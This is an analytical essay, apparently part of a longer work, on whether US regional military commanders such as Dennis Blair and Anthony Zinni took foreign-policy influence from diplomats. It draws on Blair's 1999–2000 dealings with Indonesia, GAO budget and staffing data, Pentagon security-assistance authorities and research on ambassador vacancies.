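There is less to tell about Wilhelm, whose Southern Command covered Latin America. Fallows describes him as a Marine veteran of Vietnam who came to coordinate campaigns against drugs and drug lords. Priest spent time with American troops who were helping Colombia fight drug traffickers. The anti-drug work must have brought Wilhelm into regular contact with Latin American governments, but fighting drugs was already Washington's policy, so the work is poor evidence that he influenced the policy or defied the diplomats.

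Much of the commands' foreign work was like this, and people far below the commander did it. At an American base outside Abuja, Nigeria's capital, Major Mike Bownas told Priest that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "accomplishing foreign policy objectives". He added, "We really are the CinC's foreign policy tool." Bownas may have meant that the commander used his troops to carry out the President's foreign policy, or that the commander had a foreign policy of his own.

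### Blair's messages to General Wiranto

Dennis Blair's dealings with Indonesia are a better test, because American officials disagreed about them at the time. Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In 1999 it let the territory vote on independence, while militias backed by the Indonesian army attacked supporters of independence. The Pentagon regarded the head of Indonesia's armed forces, General Wiranto, as a reformer and wanted to help him.

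According to Priest's Post article *Standing Up to State and Congress* (2000), the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the President, sent Blair to see Wiranto on 8 April 1999. Blair was to warn the general to stop the violence. Officials who had read a cable about the trip told Priest that Blair was cordial and said he looked forward to Indonesia resuming its "proper role as a leader in the region". He invited Wiranto to a seminar in Hawaii, promised to train troops in crowd control, and said he would work to restore an American training programme for Indonesian officers that Congress had stopped funding in 1992.

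The journalist Allan Nairn had already made a much harsher accusation in The Nation's *US Complicity in Timor*. He wrote that Blair was supposed to tell Wiranto to shut the militias down but "did the opposite". Indonesian officers told Nairn that Wiranto was delighted and that they took the meeting as a green light. These officers had a reason to spread the blame, but Nairn also quoted the classified cable, whose only passage about the militias was mild. In that passage, Wiranto said he would disarm the militias and the independence fighters at the same time, and Blair reminded him that "fairly or unfairly" other countries were judging Indonesia by East Timor.

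Two days before the meeting, militias had massacred people at a church in the town of Liquica. Priest wrote that the massacre killed 57 people, and that Blair learned of it in the week after he met Wiranto and then complained to him. Ten years later, when President Obama nominated Blair as Director of National Intelligence, Nairn accused him in *US Intel Nominee Lied About 99 Massacre* of lying about when he knew. Pacific Command's analysts in Hawaii had been tracking the militias since May 1998, so Blair must have known about the violence in general, but he may not have known about Liquica on 8 April.

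Blair has consistently denied having his own policy. At a Pentagon briefing on 24 September 1999, a reporter asked about the claim that he had been tougher in public than in private. According to the transcript in Scoop's *Pacific Commander Talks US Relations With The TNI* (1999), Blair replied that he had said the same thing everywhere, that relations would improve if the Indonesian military behaved professionally and Indonesia would end up isolated if it behaved badly. He would not describe "what was said between two people in a room". Democracy Now!'s *Blair Denies Backing Indonesian Atrocities in East Timor* (2009) reported that at his confirmation hearing in January 2009 he denied carrying out his own policy and said he had told the Indonesian military to end the killings.

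Both sides could be partly right. Blair may have raised everything he was supposed to and still left Wiranto with the impression that the Americans cared more about good relations than about East Timor. Ed McWilliams, a former American diplomat in Jakarta, told United Press International for its article *Indonesia questions dog spy pick* that Blair's "virtual silence" on East Timor led the generals and their militias to step up their attacks. It is hard to prove what would have happened if Blair had been blunter.

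Even if Blair softened the NSC's message, he was following the military's general view. In 2019 the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, released many of the embassy's reports from the period. A researcher named Simpson, whose briefing notes appear in The Jakarta Post's *US stood by as Indonesia deployed militia in Timor Leste conflict* (2019), concluded that military officials had resisted pressuring the Indonesian armed forces because they thought the country needed those forces for stability during its transition to democracy.

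On 30 August 1999 the East Timorese voted overwhelmingly for independence. Blair told Priest that he thought "touchdown!", and his party set off to congratulate Wiranto on a smooth vote. Then the militias began burning the territory and killing thousands, and the NSC gave Blair a different message to deliver. He arrived at Wiranto's headquarters with one aide, but the Indonesians were expecting a delegation and had set out sixteen teacups. Blair asked to see Wiranto alone.

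*CINCPAC Meeting with General Wiranto* (1999), a U.S. State Department cable by the American ambassador, J. Stapleton Roy, is a better record of this meeting, which took place on 9 September. Blair spoke to Wiranto for forty minutes and left him two pages of prepared talking points. They stated that East Timor had "descended into anarchy" and that the armed forces had failed to keep their commitments. They also stated that a group of countries was willing to send a multinational force, and that it would be "impossible to explain" if Indonesia refused to admit it. The talking points included an assurance that the United States did not want Indonesia to break up.

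Blair added remarks of his own. Speaking "as a friend", he urged Wiranto to pull back from disaster and take control of East Timor. He then briefed Roy before leaving the country. Priest was told that Blair also announced the end of military relations. The talking points do not mention that, but the government removed parts of the cable before releasing it. In the released text, Roy did not complain that Blair had departed from his instructions.

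In September, then, Blair was an envoy carrying Washington's message, probably chosen for his rank and his acquaintance with Wiranto. Indonesia soon admitted an Australian-led peacekeeping force. A press report reproduced by the National Security Archive credits pressure from the American military, but Blair's talking points referred to condemnation from around the world, so it is hard to say how much his visit contributed.

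The crisis also tested a common argument for this kind of diplomacy, that friendships between officers help in an emergency. At the September briefing Blair said past contact had been useful because the two sides could talk "in a common language". A year later he admitted to Priest that neither he nor his subordinates had tried to stop the violence before it got worse by contacting the Indonesian officers whom the United States had trained. He said it was "fairly rare" for such friendships to help resolve a crisis. Indonesia's human rights commission later named fifteen officers in connection with crimes in East Timor, five of whom had attended the American training programme.

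### Blair's visit over the ambassador's objections

Blair also wanted the countries of Asia to form "security communities", in which they would hold exercises together and agree on disarmament and security pacts. He accepted that this might limit American as well as Chinese power in the region. The State and Defense Departments both opposed the idea at first. When his staff told him so, he replied "Got it" and carried on. By September 2000, Priest wrote, the concept was "filtering into U.S. policy". If she was right, this is the clearest example of a commander starting a policy that diplomats did not want, but she gave few details of what had changed.

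She gave a much fuller account of his next trip to Indonesia. After the violence in East Timor, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Patrick Leahy that set conditions for restoring military ties. Indonesia had to prosecute those responsible, let refugees return, stop militia raids from West Timor and cooperate with the UN peacekeepers. Early in 2000 Blair asked to visit Jakarta, which would make him the first high-ranking American officer to go there since the sanctions began. He thought the United States would lose its influence over the Indonesian military if it stayed away.

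Robert Gelbard, who had replaced Roy as ambassador, thought the visit was premature and, unusually, cabled the State Department to oppose it. Militia violence was increasing. The Indonesian military would not let Gelbard fly his plane to other troubled provinces, and the defence minister refused to meet him. He later told Priest that the Americans should not look keener on the relationship than the Indonesians were.

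The decision on Blair's trip went to the deputies committee, made up of the second-ranking officials from the NSC, the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Staff. They discussed it at several meetings. Cohen's civilian advisers and the Joint Staff supported the trip, and the State Department opposed it because Indonesia had met none of Leahy's conditions. The committee sided with Blair but told him to explain to the Indonesians what they had to do before military ties could resume.

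Blair was not sure what that was. "What's the finish line?" he asked his staff, and the Joint Staff's answer was in effect that they would know it when they saw it. The day before he left Hawaii, his officers reviewed a report from the defense attaché in Jakarta, who also recommended postponing the trip. Blair said he would go ahead unless there was "some huge cataclysmic event".

Gelbard had lost the argument about the visit but still controlled much of it. He changed Blair's schedule, ruled out a meeting with the defence minister who had snubbed him, and went with Blair to see the military leaders. He also invited Blair to stay at his residence, where they had time to talk. When an Indonesian general said that East Timor was "behind us", Blair told him that the army had "committed reprehensible acts" and had to hold trials. Gelbard was surprised and pleased. He said the Indonesians were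 furious because they were not used to hearing the American government speak "in one voice".

Before Blair left, the two men wrote a joint cable to Washington. They proposed to work first with Indonesia's navy, air force and marines, and to leave out the much more powerful army until it had made more progress. The deputies committee approved the plan on 17 May 2000. In the first phase, the United States would offer high-level visits, conferences, ship visits and small exchanges.

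In his review for *The Foreign Service Journal*, Casavis wrote that Priest's book shows Blair outmanoeuvring Gelbard and changing American policy towards Indonesia. Her 2000 article supports only part of that. Blair did defeat the ambassador over the visit, but he had no authority to overrule Gelbard and had to persuade the President's senior officials. The two men then wrote the policy that followed together, and it kept the Indonesian army at a distance, as Gelbard had wanted. By the end of the summer Washington had put the plan on hold because army-backed violence had increased again, and Blair and Gelbard were still shouting at each other over the telephone about whether the army was improving.

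## How much more money and staff do the commands have than the diplomats?

According to Michael O'Hanlon's Brookings review of *The Mission*, Dana Priest argued that the military under President Clinton came to "surpass its civilian leaders in resources and influence around the world". She thought the resources and influence were connected, telling C-SPAN that the State Department's budget was cut while the commanders' role was growing, and that the military took over many of the diplomats' jobs. But the size of the gap depends heavily on whether one counts the ships, aircraft and combat troops that a commander can call on.

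### What a commander could spend around 2000

O'Hanlon estimated that each regional command had $50 million to $100 million a year in "walking around money", which a commander could use with few restrictions. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Commanders also had funds for training foreign forces and building infrastructure. O'Hanlon thought they could spend this money more freely than the US Agency for International Development, the government's main aid agency, could spend its own. He put the joint staff of a typical command at several thousand.

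Commanders could also travel more easily than diplomats. Priest, whom James Fallows quotes in the Washington Monthly, wrote that the Pentagon gave each regional commander a long-distance aircraft and a fleet of helicopters, with tanker aircraft available for very long trips. The Secretary of State was the only American diplomat who always had a plane. Other State Department officials, including the assistant secretaries responsible for the same regions, flew on commercial airlines or asked for spare seats on military flights. A commander could therefore take 35 staff to several capitals in one trip without planning around airline timetables.

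The diplomats had much more money in total. Edwards and Solarz (1997), in *Foreign Policy Tools*, put the international affairs budget for 1997 at $19.6 billion, a little over 1 percent of federal spending. It paid for embassies, foreign aid and related activities such as financing exports. Even if each of the four regional commanders of the time had $100 million in flexible money, their combined total would have been only about 2 percent of that budget.

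However, the State Department had trouble finding even small sums quickly. Edwards and Solarz, both former members of Congress, said it could not provide $2 million to monitor a ceasefire between Kurdish factions in northern Iraq. The fighting resumed, Saddam Hussein used it as a pretext to send in troops, and the United States responded with military action that cost several times as much. To help stabilise Haiti, the department had to cut economic support for Turkey. Edwards and Solarz were campaigning for a bigger budget, and $2 million might not have kept the Kurdish factions apart. Still, a foreign government may find an official who can provide $2 million at short notice more useful than a department whose billions are already committed.

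### What the auditors counted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a more careful count of the commands' resources. GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2013) covers the Pacific, European, Southern, Northern and Africa Commands. It counts "authorized positions", the military and civilian posts that the Pentagon had approved for funding. The total rose from about 6,800 in fiscal year 2001 to just over 10,100 in fiscal year 2012, an increase of about 50 percent.

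Most of that growth came from creating new commands. Northern Command and Africa Command did not exist in 2001, so three commands held the 6,800 positions, an average of almost 2,300 each. In 2012, five commands averaged about 2,000 each. The three older commands added almost 400 positions to their special operations headquarters, but about 420 positions moved from European Command to the new Africa Command.

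O'Hanlon's "several thousand" therefore looks high for a typical command, especially since GAO also counted subordinate headquarters such as those in Korea and Japan. An archived copy of U.S. Southern Command's *About Us* page lists "more than 1,200" military and civilian personnel.

The staffs also became more civilian between 2004 and 2012, as civilian positions nearly doubled from about 2,370 to 4,450 and military positions fell from about 6,250 to 5,670. Pentagon officials said this was partly because they had converted military and contractor jobs into civilian ones.

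Costs grew faster than staff. After adjusting for inflation, GAO found that the five commands' spending on their missions and headquarters more than doubled, from about $500 million in fiscal year 2007 to $1.1 billion in 2012. The figures for each command, without the adjustment, were:

| Command | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | $161 million | $246 million |
| European | $46 million | $130 million |
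| Africa | $51 million (start-up costs) | $276 million |
| Northern | $159 million | $206 million |
| Southern | $42 million | $202 million |

These sums cover civilian pay, contractors, travel and equipment. GAO left out military pay, money for the wars, and spending at the commands by other bodies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency. It could not determine how the number of contractors had changed because the commands had not kept consistent records. In 2012 Northern Command reported the equivalent of 460 full-time contractors, and European Command reported 169.

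The most important omission from the 2013 totals is Central Command, which Zinni once led and which people mention most often when they talk about proconsuls. GAO excluded it because it was supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. GAO later reviewed Central Command separately in *Defense Headquarters*, and called in the subtitle for guidance on moving the command's costs into the Pentagon's regular budget.

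The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps also have their own headquarters under each regional command. In 2012 these had another 7,800 positions and cost $605 million. Adding them to the commands' own totals would overstate the commanders' resources, because these headquarters also organise, train and equip forces for their services.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon periodically check whether the commands still needed all their positions. The Pentagon refused, saying it had set limits on the commands' staff twice since 2008 and had already made cuts. It had also considered merging some commands to save $900 million over four years, but the Joint Staff doubted that mergers would save that much.

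### Comparing a command with a bureau

The fairest comparison would be between one command and one State Department regional bureau, including its embassies, in the same year, but the two departments' accounts make this difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Southern Command (SOUTHCOM)*, the Pentagon's budget documents do not give total funding for each command. The services generally pay for the forces, and the command's own money goes mostly to its headquarters and mission support.

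The State Department's spending is also hard to compare. At a hearing after Congress reformed military aid (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 115-666*), a senator pointed out that four of the department's functional bureaus had important roles in security assistance, each with its own budget, and that all the regional bureaus were involved as well. The two departments also divide the world differently. The State Department's bureau for the Americas deals with Mexico and Canada, which the Pentagon assigns to Northern Command rather than Southern Command. Comparing Southern Command's $202 million with that bureau's budget would therefore mean comparing different countries and different kinds of work.

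Worldwide totals are cruder, but they show how much the answer depends on whether combat forces are counted. In the same collection as Edwards and Solarz's essay, O'Hanlon put national security spending in 1997 at $268 billion, almost fourteen times the $19.6 billion for international affairs. But most of the security spending paid for things such as fighter squadrons, submarines and soldiers' salaries, which the United States would need even if its commanders did no diplomacy.

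The diplomats have more money than the commands if we leave out the forces. GAO counted $1.1 billion at five commands in 2012, about one-eighteenth of the international affairs budget for 1997. Roughly half of that budget was development aid, but even without it the civilian side had around nine times as much as the commands. GAO's figure omits Central Command and military pay, but those are unlikely to close the gap. Pay and benefits would have to average about $1.5 million a year for each of the 5,670 military staff to close it. Inflation between 1997 and 2012 also makes the commands' budget look larger by comparison than it was.

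The State Department also had far more positions at overseas posts than the Defense Department in 2006, according to *The Foreign Service Journal*. The commander's advantage was a staff of over a thousand people who worked in one place, for one boss, on the whole region.

### Money for foreign armies

Headquarters budgets leave out most of the money the Pentagon spends on training and equipping foreign forces, the area where the Defense Department gained the most on the State Department. Before September 2001, the State Department led most military aid and the Defense Department carried it out. *Toward a Strategic Vision* (Riotto and Ross, 2026) explains how that changed. This history largely reflects the Defense Department's view, since it comes from the Pentagon's university for security cooperation and Ross once ran this work at the Pentagon.

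The State Department's main grant programme, Foreign Military Financing, helped governments buy American weapons and training. It was slow and tended to follow the recipient's wishes. After 2001, commanders wanted particular countries to quickly learn particular skills for fighting terrorists. A former Pentagon official recalled that his colleagues had to use about nine legal authorities and five or six sources of money to equip Georgia's forces.

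In Section 1206 of the defense act for fiscal year 2006, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $200 million of its operating budget on training and equipping foreign forces. The State Department kept its grant programme, but the Pentagon now had a worldwide fund of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Assistance and Cooperation* describes a "joint formulation" arrangement from that year, in which the two departments would plan projects together, with the Pentagon in the lead.

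Congress intended Section 1206 as a two-year trial, but kept extending it and made it permanent in 2014. In the defense act for fiscal year 2017, Congress merged many overlapping military aid laws. Section 333 of Title 10 is now the Pentagon's main legal authority for building up foreign forces.

According to GAO's *Building Partner Capacity* (2023), the Pentagon allocated nearly $5.6 billion through Section 333 in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or about $1.1 billion a year. That is more than five times the original limit under Section 1206. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Section 333 also covers work against drug trafficking and organised crime, border security and defence against cyberattacks.

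The wars cost far more. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2022, the Pentagon gave Afghanistan's forces $81 billion through a separate fund, or nearly $5 billion a year for one country. The Pentagon's total spending on foreign forces is therefore a poor measure of how powerful regional commanders became, because most of it went to wars that presidents decided to fight. President Bush had made training local armies central to his plans for leaving Iraq, and the coalition took a similar approach in Afghanistan.

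Commanders helped create some of these programmes. Riotto and Ross write that commanders "sought and obtained" several specialised powers, and a former Senate staff member told them that Congress had approved new ones in deference to the commanders' demands. By 2016 the Pentagon had more than a hundred powers for working with foreign forces. GAO counted 143, but this was too high because it included one repealed law at least seven times.

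### What the State Department can stop

From the beginning, Section 1206 required the State Department to "concur" with, or approve, each project. Riotto and Ross found that in practice the department often had limited ability to refuse. The Pentagon presented projects as urgent and essential to national security, and the programme's emphasis on speed left little time for review. In 2008 a task force reported that some members of Congress feared commanders would use the money to help foreign forces without considering wider American interests.

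The U.S. Code now requires the Secretary of State's concurrence "to conduct or support any program" under section 333, and it requires the State and Defense Departments to develop and plan each programme together. The State Department can therefore block a programme, and it has a legal right to help design it.

In a companion report, also called *Building Partner Capacity* (2023), GAO explains that planning for section 333 begins at the regional commands. Suppose Africa Command wants to give patrol boats to a West African navy. Its staff draft a proposal and send it to Washington. If the State Department objects because the navy has been attacking fishermen, it can refuse to concur, and the navy will not receive the boats under section 333. But by then the command may have been working on the idea for months, and the navy's officers may be expecting the boats. Refusing could damage relations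 with the country, so diplomats might settle for smaller changes.

The State Department also cannot use its veto to make the Pentagon pay for something else. If the ambassador would rather help the country's courts, section 333 provides no money for that. However, diplomats might welcome a condition in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Appendix 8*, part of the Pentagon's manual for these programmes. Before a section 333 programme starts, an American agency must be helping the country manage and oversee its forces, or be committed to doing so.

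In 2023 GAO recommended that the State and Defense departments write down when and how State should take part in planning, including how long it should have to review a project. The Pentagon agreed and reported in January 2024 that it was planning a memorandum of understanding. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. By then the law had required joint planning for more than eight years, but there was still no agreement on when diplomats would see a proposal.

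The State Department's approval under section 333 covers only some of what the Pentagon does with foreign forces. The Congressional Research Service lists separate powers for exchanging personnel, training with friendly forces, supporting operations and running regional study centres, among other activities. Only some of the Pentagon's powers require the State Department's concurrence. Congress asked only for coordination on the wider plans, not agreement. According to the Defense Security Cooperation University (2024), the defense act for fiscal year 2022 requires the Secretary of Defense to produce a security cooperation strategy for each of the six regional commands "in coordination with" the Secretary of State.

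### Does a bigger staff mean more influence?

Staff numbers are a poor measure of diplomatic influence, because the functional commands, which have no region, grew faster than the regional ones. In a separate review, GAO found that the functional commands grew from 5,731 positions in fiscal year 2004 to 10,515 in 2013, an increase of 83 percent. The five regional commands grew by only about 17 percent between 2004 and 2012. Some functional commands do work with foreign forces, especially Special Operations Command, but nobody calls the head of Transportation Command a proconsul. The Pentagon attributed the functional commands' growth to new missions, which could also explain much of the growth in the regional commands.

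A large part of a regional commander's staff prepares for war. GAO describes typical headquarters with sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, long-range planning and communications. Priest confirmed in her C-SPAN interview that, when she wrote her book, the military had 33 classified war plans for events ranging from the collapse of North Korea to instability in Somalia. These plans were only outlines, but a command still needed people to prepare them. An officer planning how to move fuel to Korea adds little to the commander's influence in Jakarta, though the same headquarters can also organise a visit there.

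The reasons for rising costs often have just as little to do with diplomacy. Southern Command's spending more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2012. In interviews with GAO, its officials attributed the increase to the 2010 Haiti earthquake response, a move into a new headquarters building, and taking over the costs of their special operations headquarters and the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. Pacific Command's costs rose partly because of an environmental study for Guam and the search for missing soldiers. The earthquake relief probably earned the United States some goodwill in Haiti, but the new building is unlikely to have given the commander more influence in Latin America.

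Commanders also do not control their own budgets. Each military department pays for the headquarters the Pentagon assigns to it: the Army for the European, Southern and Africa Commands, the Navy for the Pacific Command, and the Air Force for the Central and Northern Commands. A commander who wants more staff must apply to the Joint Staff, and senior officers from the services help decide whether to support the request. Even with that support, the new positions must compete for money with the Pentagon's other needs.

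The commands get their resources from others, who can also take them away. Kelly (2013), then the head of Southern Command, told the Senate that his headquarters faced an immediate cut of 26 percent because of a stopgap federal budget and "sequestration", the automatic spending cuts that took effect that year. Kelly was appealing to Congress for money and had every reason to stress the damage, but his need to ask shows that he lacked the independence of a governor who really ruled a province.

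The money for foreign forces is better evidence of influence, because a commander can offer it directly to a government. A defence minister has good reason to meet a commander who might provide a radar system. A former Senate staff member told Riotto and Ross that Section 1206 was like "a piggy bank for combatant commanders", who used it for gifts they could announce on visits.

This kind of access did not necessarily get Washington what it wanted. By June 2008 the United States had spent more than $10 billion on the Afghan army, but GAO found that only 2 of the army's 105 units were fully capable of their main task. The Pentagon also could not easily direct the money to match its policy. Ross recalled that when President Obama wanted to give more attention to Asia, Pentagon officials "really didn't have much ability" to move security cooperation resources there from other regions.

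Diplomats could benefit from the Pentagon's money too. Jeffrey Nadaner, who supervised Section 1206 at the Pentagon, said that ambassadors and other senior officials increasingly used the program so that they would have something to announce. An ambassador who knew about a project in time could present it to the host government as the embassy's achievement, even though the Pentagon was paying for it.

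## Why did influence move from diplomats to commanders?

People who think the commanders gained at the diplomats' expense have blamed Congress, the Clinton administration, the State Department, foreign governments and the generals, and many blame several at once. Larry Butler was an American ambassador and later civilian deputy to the head of European Command. His *Creeping Foreign Policy Militarization or Creeping State Department Irrelevance?* lists the Pentagon's budget, the commands' regional organisation, the State Department's priorities and its absence from places where the military operates. He concludes that the answer is "all of the above".

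We can partly separate these causes because some existed long before anyone complained about proconsuls, and others applied equally to commanders who never became known for diplomacy.

### The 1986 law

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 moved power from the service chiefs to the commanders, and it may also have increased the commanders' influence abroad. Before the Act, a king who wanted both an air defence exercise and a visit from American warships might have doubted that one officer could arrange both. Afterwards, the commander had clear authority over Army, Navy and Air Force units in the region and answered directly to the Secretary of Defense.

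But some American generals had far more political power forty years earlier. Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation of Japan from 1945, and his staff drafted the constitution that Japan still has. Lucius Clay helped run the American zone of Germany from 1945 and was its military governor from 1947 until 1949, when a civilian high commissioner, John McCloy, took over. So a general could become the most important American in a country without the 1986 Act.

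We can learn less about the 1990s from MacArthur and Clay, however. Germany and Japan had surrendered, so the two generals could give orders to local officials, whereas Zinni had to ask the Gulf's rulers for permission to use their airfields. The occupations show that a general can have great political power without the Act, but not that Zinni and Blair would have had as much influence without it.

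Section 164 of *Title 10* gives the heads of two functional commands, Transportation Command and Strategic Command, the same authority over their forces as it gives the head of Central Command. They also report to the Secretary of Defense and use forces that the services provide. Yet neither has a diplomatic role comparable to Zinni's or Blair's. Neither the legal powers nor the use of military forces, then, seems to be enough to give a commander diplomatic influence. This is an inference from the law and the commands' missions, not a finding from research on the commanders.

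Functional commanders sometimes have reason to talk to foreign governments too. Transportation Command, for example, needs airports and harbours in other countries. But it mostly moves troops and supplies for someone else's operation. A foreign president worried about a rebellion would rather talk to the regional commander, who can offer training, exercises and perhaps protection.

### Orders to "shape" the region

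Zinni traced his diplomatic work to Defense Secretary Cohen's instruction to "shape" the region. If he was right, the commanders did this work because a member of the President's cabinet assigned it to them, not because they took it from the diplomats.

The instruction accounts well for the conferences, the visits and the exercises at which American troops also built schools, but less well for Blair's "security communities", which both the State and Defense Departments opposed at first. It also doesn't explain why the administration gave so much of this work to soldiers. Zinni was unsure about the ambassadors' part, which suggests that the Pentagon expanded the commanders' job without anyone planning a matching job for the diplomats.

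### One commander and forty ambassadors

Butler thought the way the State and Defense Departments divide the world gave the military an advantage. He described the regional commands as having "effective control over policy and activities" across their areas. But an assistant secretary of state had to work through many ambassadors, sometimes forty or more, each protective of their own authority, and had little say over how the US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent its money.

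When Butler worked at European Command, it held an exercise to help its staff think about defending the Baltic states against a Russian attack. An important American embassy in a Nordic country found it inconvenient to take part. Butler thought the embassy had failed to invest time in the command. The embassy may also have stayed out because an ambassador's job is to manage relations with one country, and a war in the Baltic would involve many.

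The United States has had regional commands since 1947, so this regional structure alone cannot explain a change in the 1990s. It may explain why commanders benefited from the change, because when the Clinton administration wanted more contact with foreign armies, the commands already had the staff and were used to working across whole regions.

### Foreign partners and ambitious generals

Some governments had good reason to prefer a general. The Gulf monarchies bought American weapons and relied on American forces to protect them from Iraq and Iran, and Zinni could discuss both. This explanation works less well elsewhere, since the Senate staff who visited twenty countries in 2006 saw no sign that foreign governments thought the military dominated American policy. Zinni also talked very freely to Priest, which may make the Gulf look more typical than it was.

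Zinni and Blair were willing diplomats, and personality helps explain why some commanders did more diplomatic work than others. But it can't explain the timing of the shift, because there were ambitious generals, such as MacArthur, long before the 1990s.

Not every command tried to push diplomats aside. Butler says he worked to make European Command as supportive of embassies as possible, and based its plans for each country on the embassy's strategy. As a diplomat, he had reason to want this and perhaps to stress it afterwards, but his commander did let him do it.

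### Did the State Department make itself irrelevant?

Priest blamed the diplomats' decline partly on cuts to the State Department's budget. Butler counted Gordon Adams and Shoon Murray's *Mission Creep* (2014) among many works lamenting that Washington saw foreign policy through a military lens. He agreed that the State Department had lost influence to the military, but thought this was largely the department's own fault.

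Part of his complaint was that the department had taken on too many causes after the Cold War. A general remarked, "If everything is a priority for the State Department, nothing is." The department created new offices and special envoys for subjects such as religion, young people and women's affairs, and had more than fifty of them at the peak under President Obama. The consulate in Surabaya, Indonesia, made videos for Hispanic heritage month and paid for artists from Los Angeles to paint murals at a school. The embassy in Macedonia flew in a lawyer to explain an American law on officials' political activities when the country had ethnic tensions and no government.

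These examples do not prove much. Murals are cheap, and Butler gave no figures for how much time or money such projects took from other work. The examples also date from 2014 to 2017, long after Priest travelled with the commanders. In Uganda, the American embassy flew a rainbow flag to protest against the persecution of gay people, and an American officer training Ugandan troops had to deal with an angry counterpart. But two American aims conflicted there, and the embassy's wasn't obviously less important.

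Butler's evidence about Iraq is stronger because he was the deputy assistant secretary of state responsible for the country from January 2007. President Bush was sending more troops, and the State Department had to staff 15 new provincial reconstruction teams, mixed groups of civilians and soldiers who helped local governments. The department had none of the municipal water engineers and local budget experts Butler needed. Leaders of its reconstruction office said they were too busy elsewhere, although the White House had told every agency to help.

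The State Department then asked the Pentagon to lend it 129 experts from the National Guard and reserves until it could hire replacements. According to Butler, the Pentagon "went ballistic" when Secretary of State Rice told Congress about this. His Defense Department counterparts criticised him at weekly White House meetings for not replacing their people fast enough.

On 30 October 2007 the State Department held a meeting about whether to order diplomats to serve in Iraq, and one attendee called such a posting "a potential death sentence". Enough people eventually volunteered, but Butler thought no other event did as much to convince the military that diplomats were unwilling and absent partners.

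The missing water engineers support Priest's explanation, that the department could not send people, because even willing diplomats could not have done an engineer's job. The reconstruction office's refusal supports Butler's, that the department would not send them. So does a 2013 decision that had nothing to do with the budget. Shortly before the annual performance evaluations, the department sent out a message that grouped political advisers with diplomats on academic training, implying that advising a general was time away from a diplomat's regular work.

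Most of Butler's evidence comes from after 2000. It helps explain why commanders kept their influence during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it can't explain how Zinni and Blair got theirs.

Butler also described an ambassador, Ryan Crocker, who did well with far fewer people than the military had. Crocker arrived in Baghdad in 2007 with General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, a post below the regional commander's. Petraeus's force grew to more than 150,000 troops, while Crocker had perhaps 2,000 staff. Petraeus's officers also had plenty of money they could spend without the embassy's supervision.

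Petraeus called Crocker his "wingman". Crocker did not take offense, and told his deputies that the embassy would follow the military's lead because the military was doing most of the fighting. He used the goodwill this earned him to stop members of Petraeus's staff from copying the embassy's economic aid office and taking control of how the United States spent its money. He also told Petraeus that the embassy did not need a Pentagon task force that was trying to revive Iraq's state-owned factories, against the embassy's policy. According to Butler, the task force left, though it later caused similar trouble in Afghanistan.

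Crocker's and Petraeus's successors got on badly. Since an ambassador's influence can change so much when two people leave, money and troop numbers explain only part of the shift to commanders.

### What happens when an embassy has no ambassador?

In a part of his article called "Nature Abhors a Vacuum", Butler argued that soldiers take over diplomats' work when diplomats are absent. This is difficult to test, since a country may lack an American ambassador because Washington has lost interest in it. Malis (2023) found a way around this problem in *Status and Influence in the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy*.

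American ambassadors usually leave after about three years, whatever is happening in the country. Their successors are often late, because background checks, the host government's approval and the Senate's vote all take unpredictable amounts of time. Half of the gaps between ambassadors last longer than 98 days. Until the new ambassador arrives, the deputy normally runs the embassy as "chargé d'affaires". A chargé can do nearly everything an ambassador can, so any loss of influence probably has little to do with legal authority.

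Malis treated this rotation as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control produce something close to random assignment. Suppose an ambassador arrived in Peru in June 1997. That made an empty post more likely around June 2000, for reasons unrelated to events in Peru at the time. If American attention to Peru fell in mid-2000, and attention to many other countries also fell about three years after an ambassador arrived, the empty posts were probably the cause.

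Malis measured presidential attention by whether a country appeared in the President's written orders, whether its leader or the President visited the other's country, and whether it signed an agreement with the United States. In data for 1981 to 2016, an ambassador's arrival made a vacancy more likely 31 to 41 months later, with a peak at 36 months. Presidential attention was lowest 35 to 37 months after the arrival, and then recovered. Malis pointed out that any explanation other than the vacancies would require presidents to appoint ambassadors just when they expected to lose interest in a country three years later. He showed the drop in charts but did not give a single figure for its size.

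He also counted meetings and telephone calls in the presidents' daily diaries from 1946 to 1990. Presidents had roughly 1,500 with ambassadors in charge of embassies, an estimate from a sample of the diaries, and only nine with chargés who were filling in during normal relations. Seven of those nine took place because the President was visiting the country. Embassies had no ambassador 11.1 percent of the time, so the ratio of the two rates is

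(1,500 ÷ 0.889) ÷ (9 ÷ 0.111) ≈ 21.

An ambassador was therefore about 20 times as likely to meet the President as a chargé was. This simple comparison does not use the three-year rotation. Presidents may have had less reason to contact an embassy during some of the gaps between ambassadors, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

The lack of an ambassador had a much smaller effect on what embassies sent to Washington. Malis used records of State Department cables from about 120 countries between 1974 and 1979. When an embassy had no ambassador, the number of cables fell by about 2 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Classified cables, which are more likely to deal with sensitive matters, fell by 6 to 7 percent. He thought a chargé was less willing to propose policies or argue with instructions. The number of cables about military affairs hardly changed.

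Malis found that a country gets less attention from the President when its embassy has no ambassador. This supports only half of the idea that commanders filled a vacuum left by diplomats. He did not study commanders, and he did not find that anyone else takes up the country's concerns, so the absent ambassador's work may simply go undone.

His explanation of influence is more helpful. Foreign ministers, colleagues and superiors pay attention to an official when they expect others to do the same. When the President nominates an ambassador and the Senate confirms them, everyone can see whom to take seriously. A commander's four stars and personal aircraft may have a similar effect. Malis added that presidents often send special envoys without Senate confirmation, and that these envoys are influential because everyone understands that they speak for the President.

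### The empty embassies of 2026

President Trump's second term is a much harder test. If commanders gain influence when diplomats are weak, they should have gained a lot of it in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Posts without an ambassador | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 of 185 | 6% |
| 2018 | 45 of 188 | 24% |
| May 2026 | 115 of 195 | 59% |
| 27 October 2026 | 93 of 196 | 47% |

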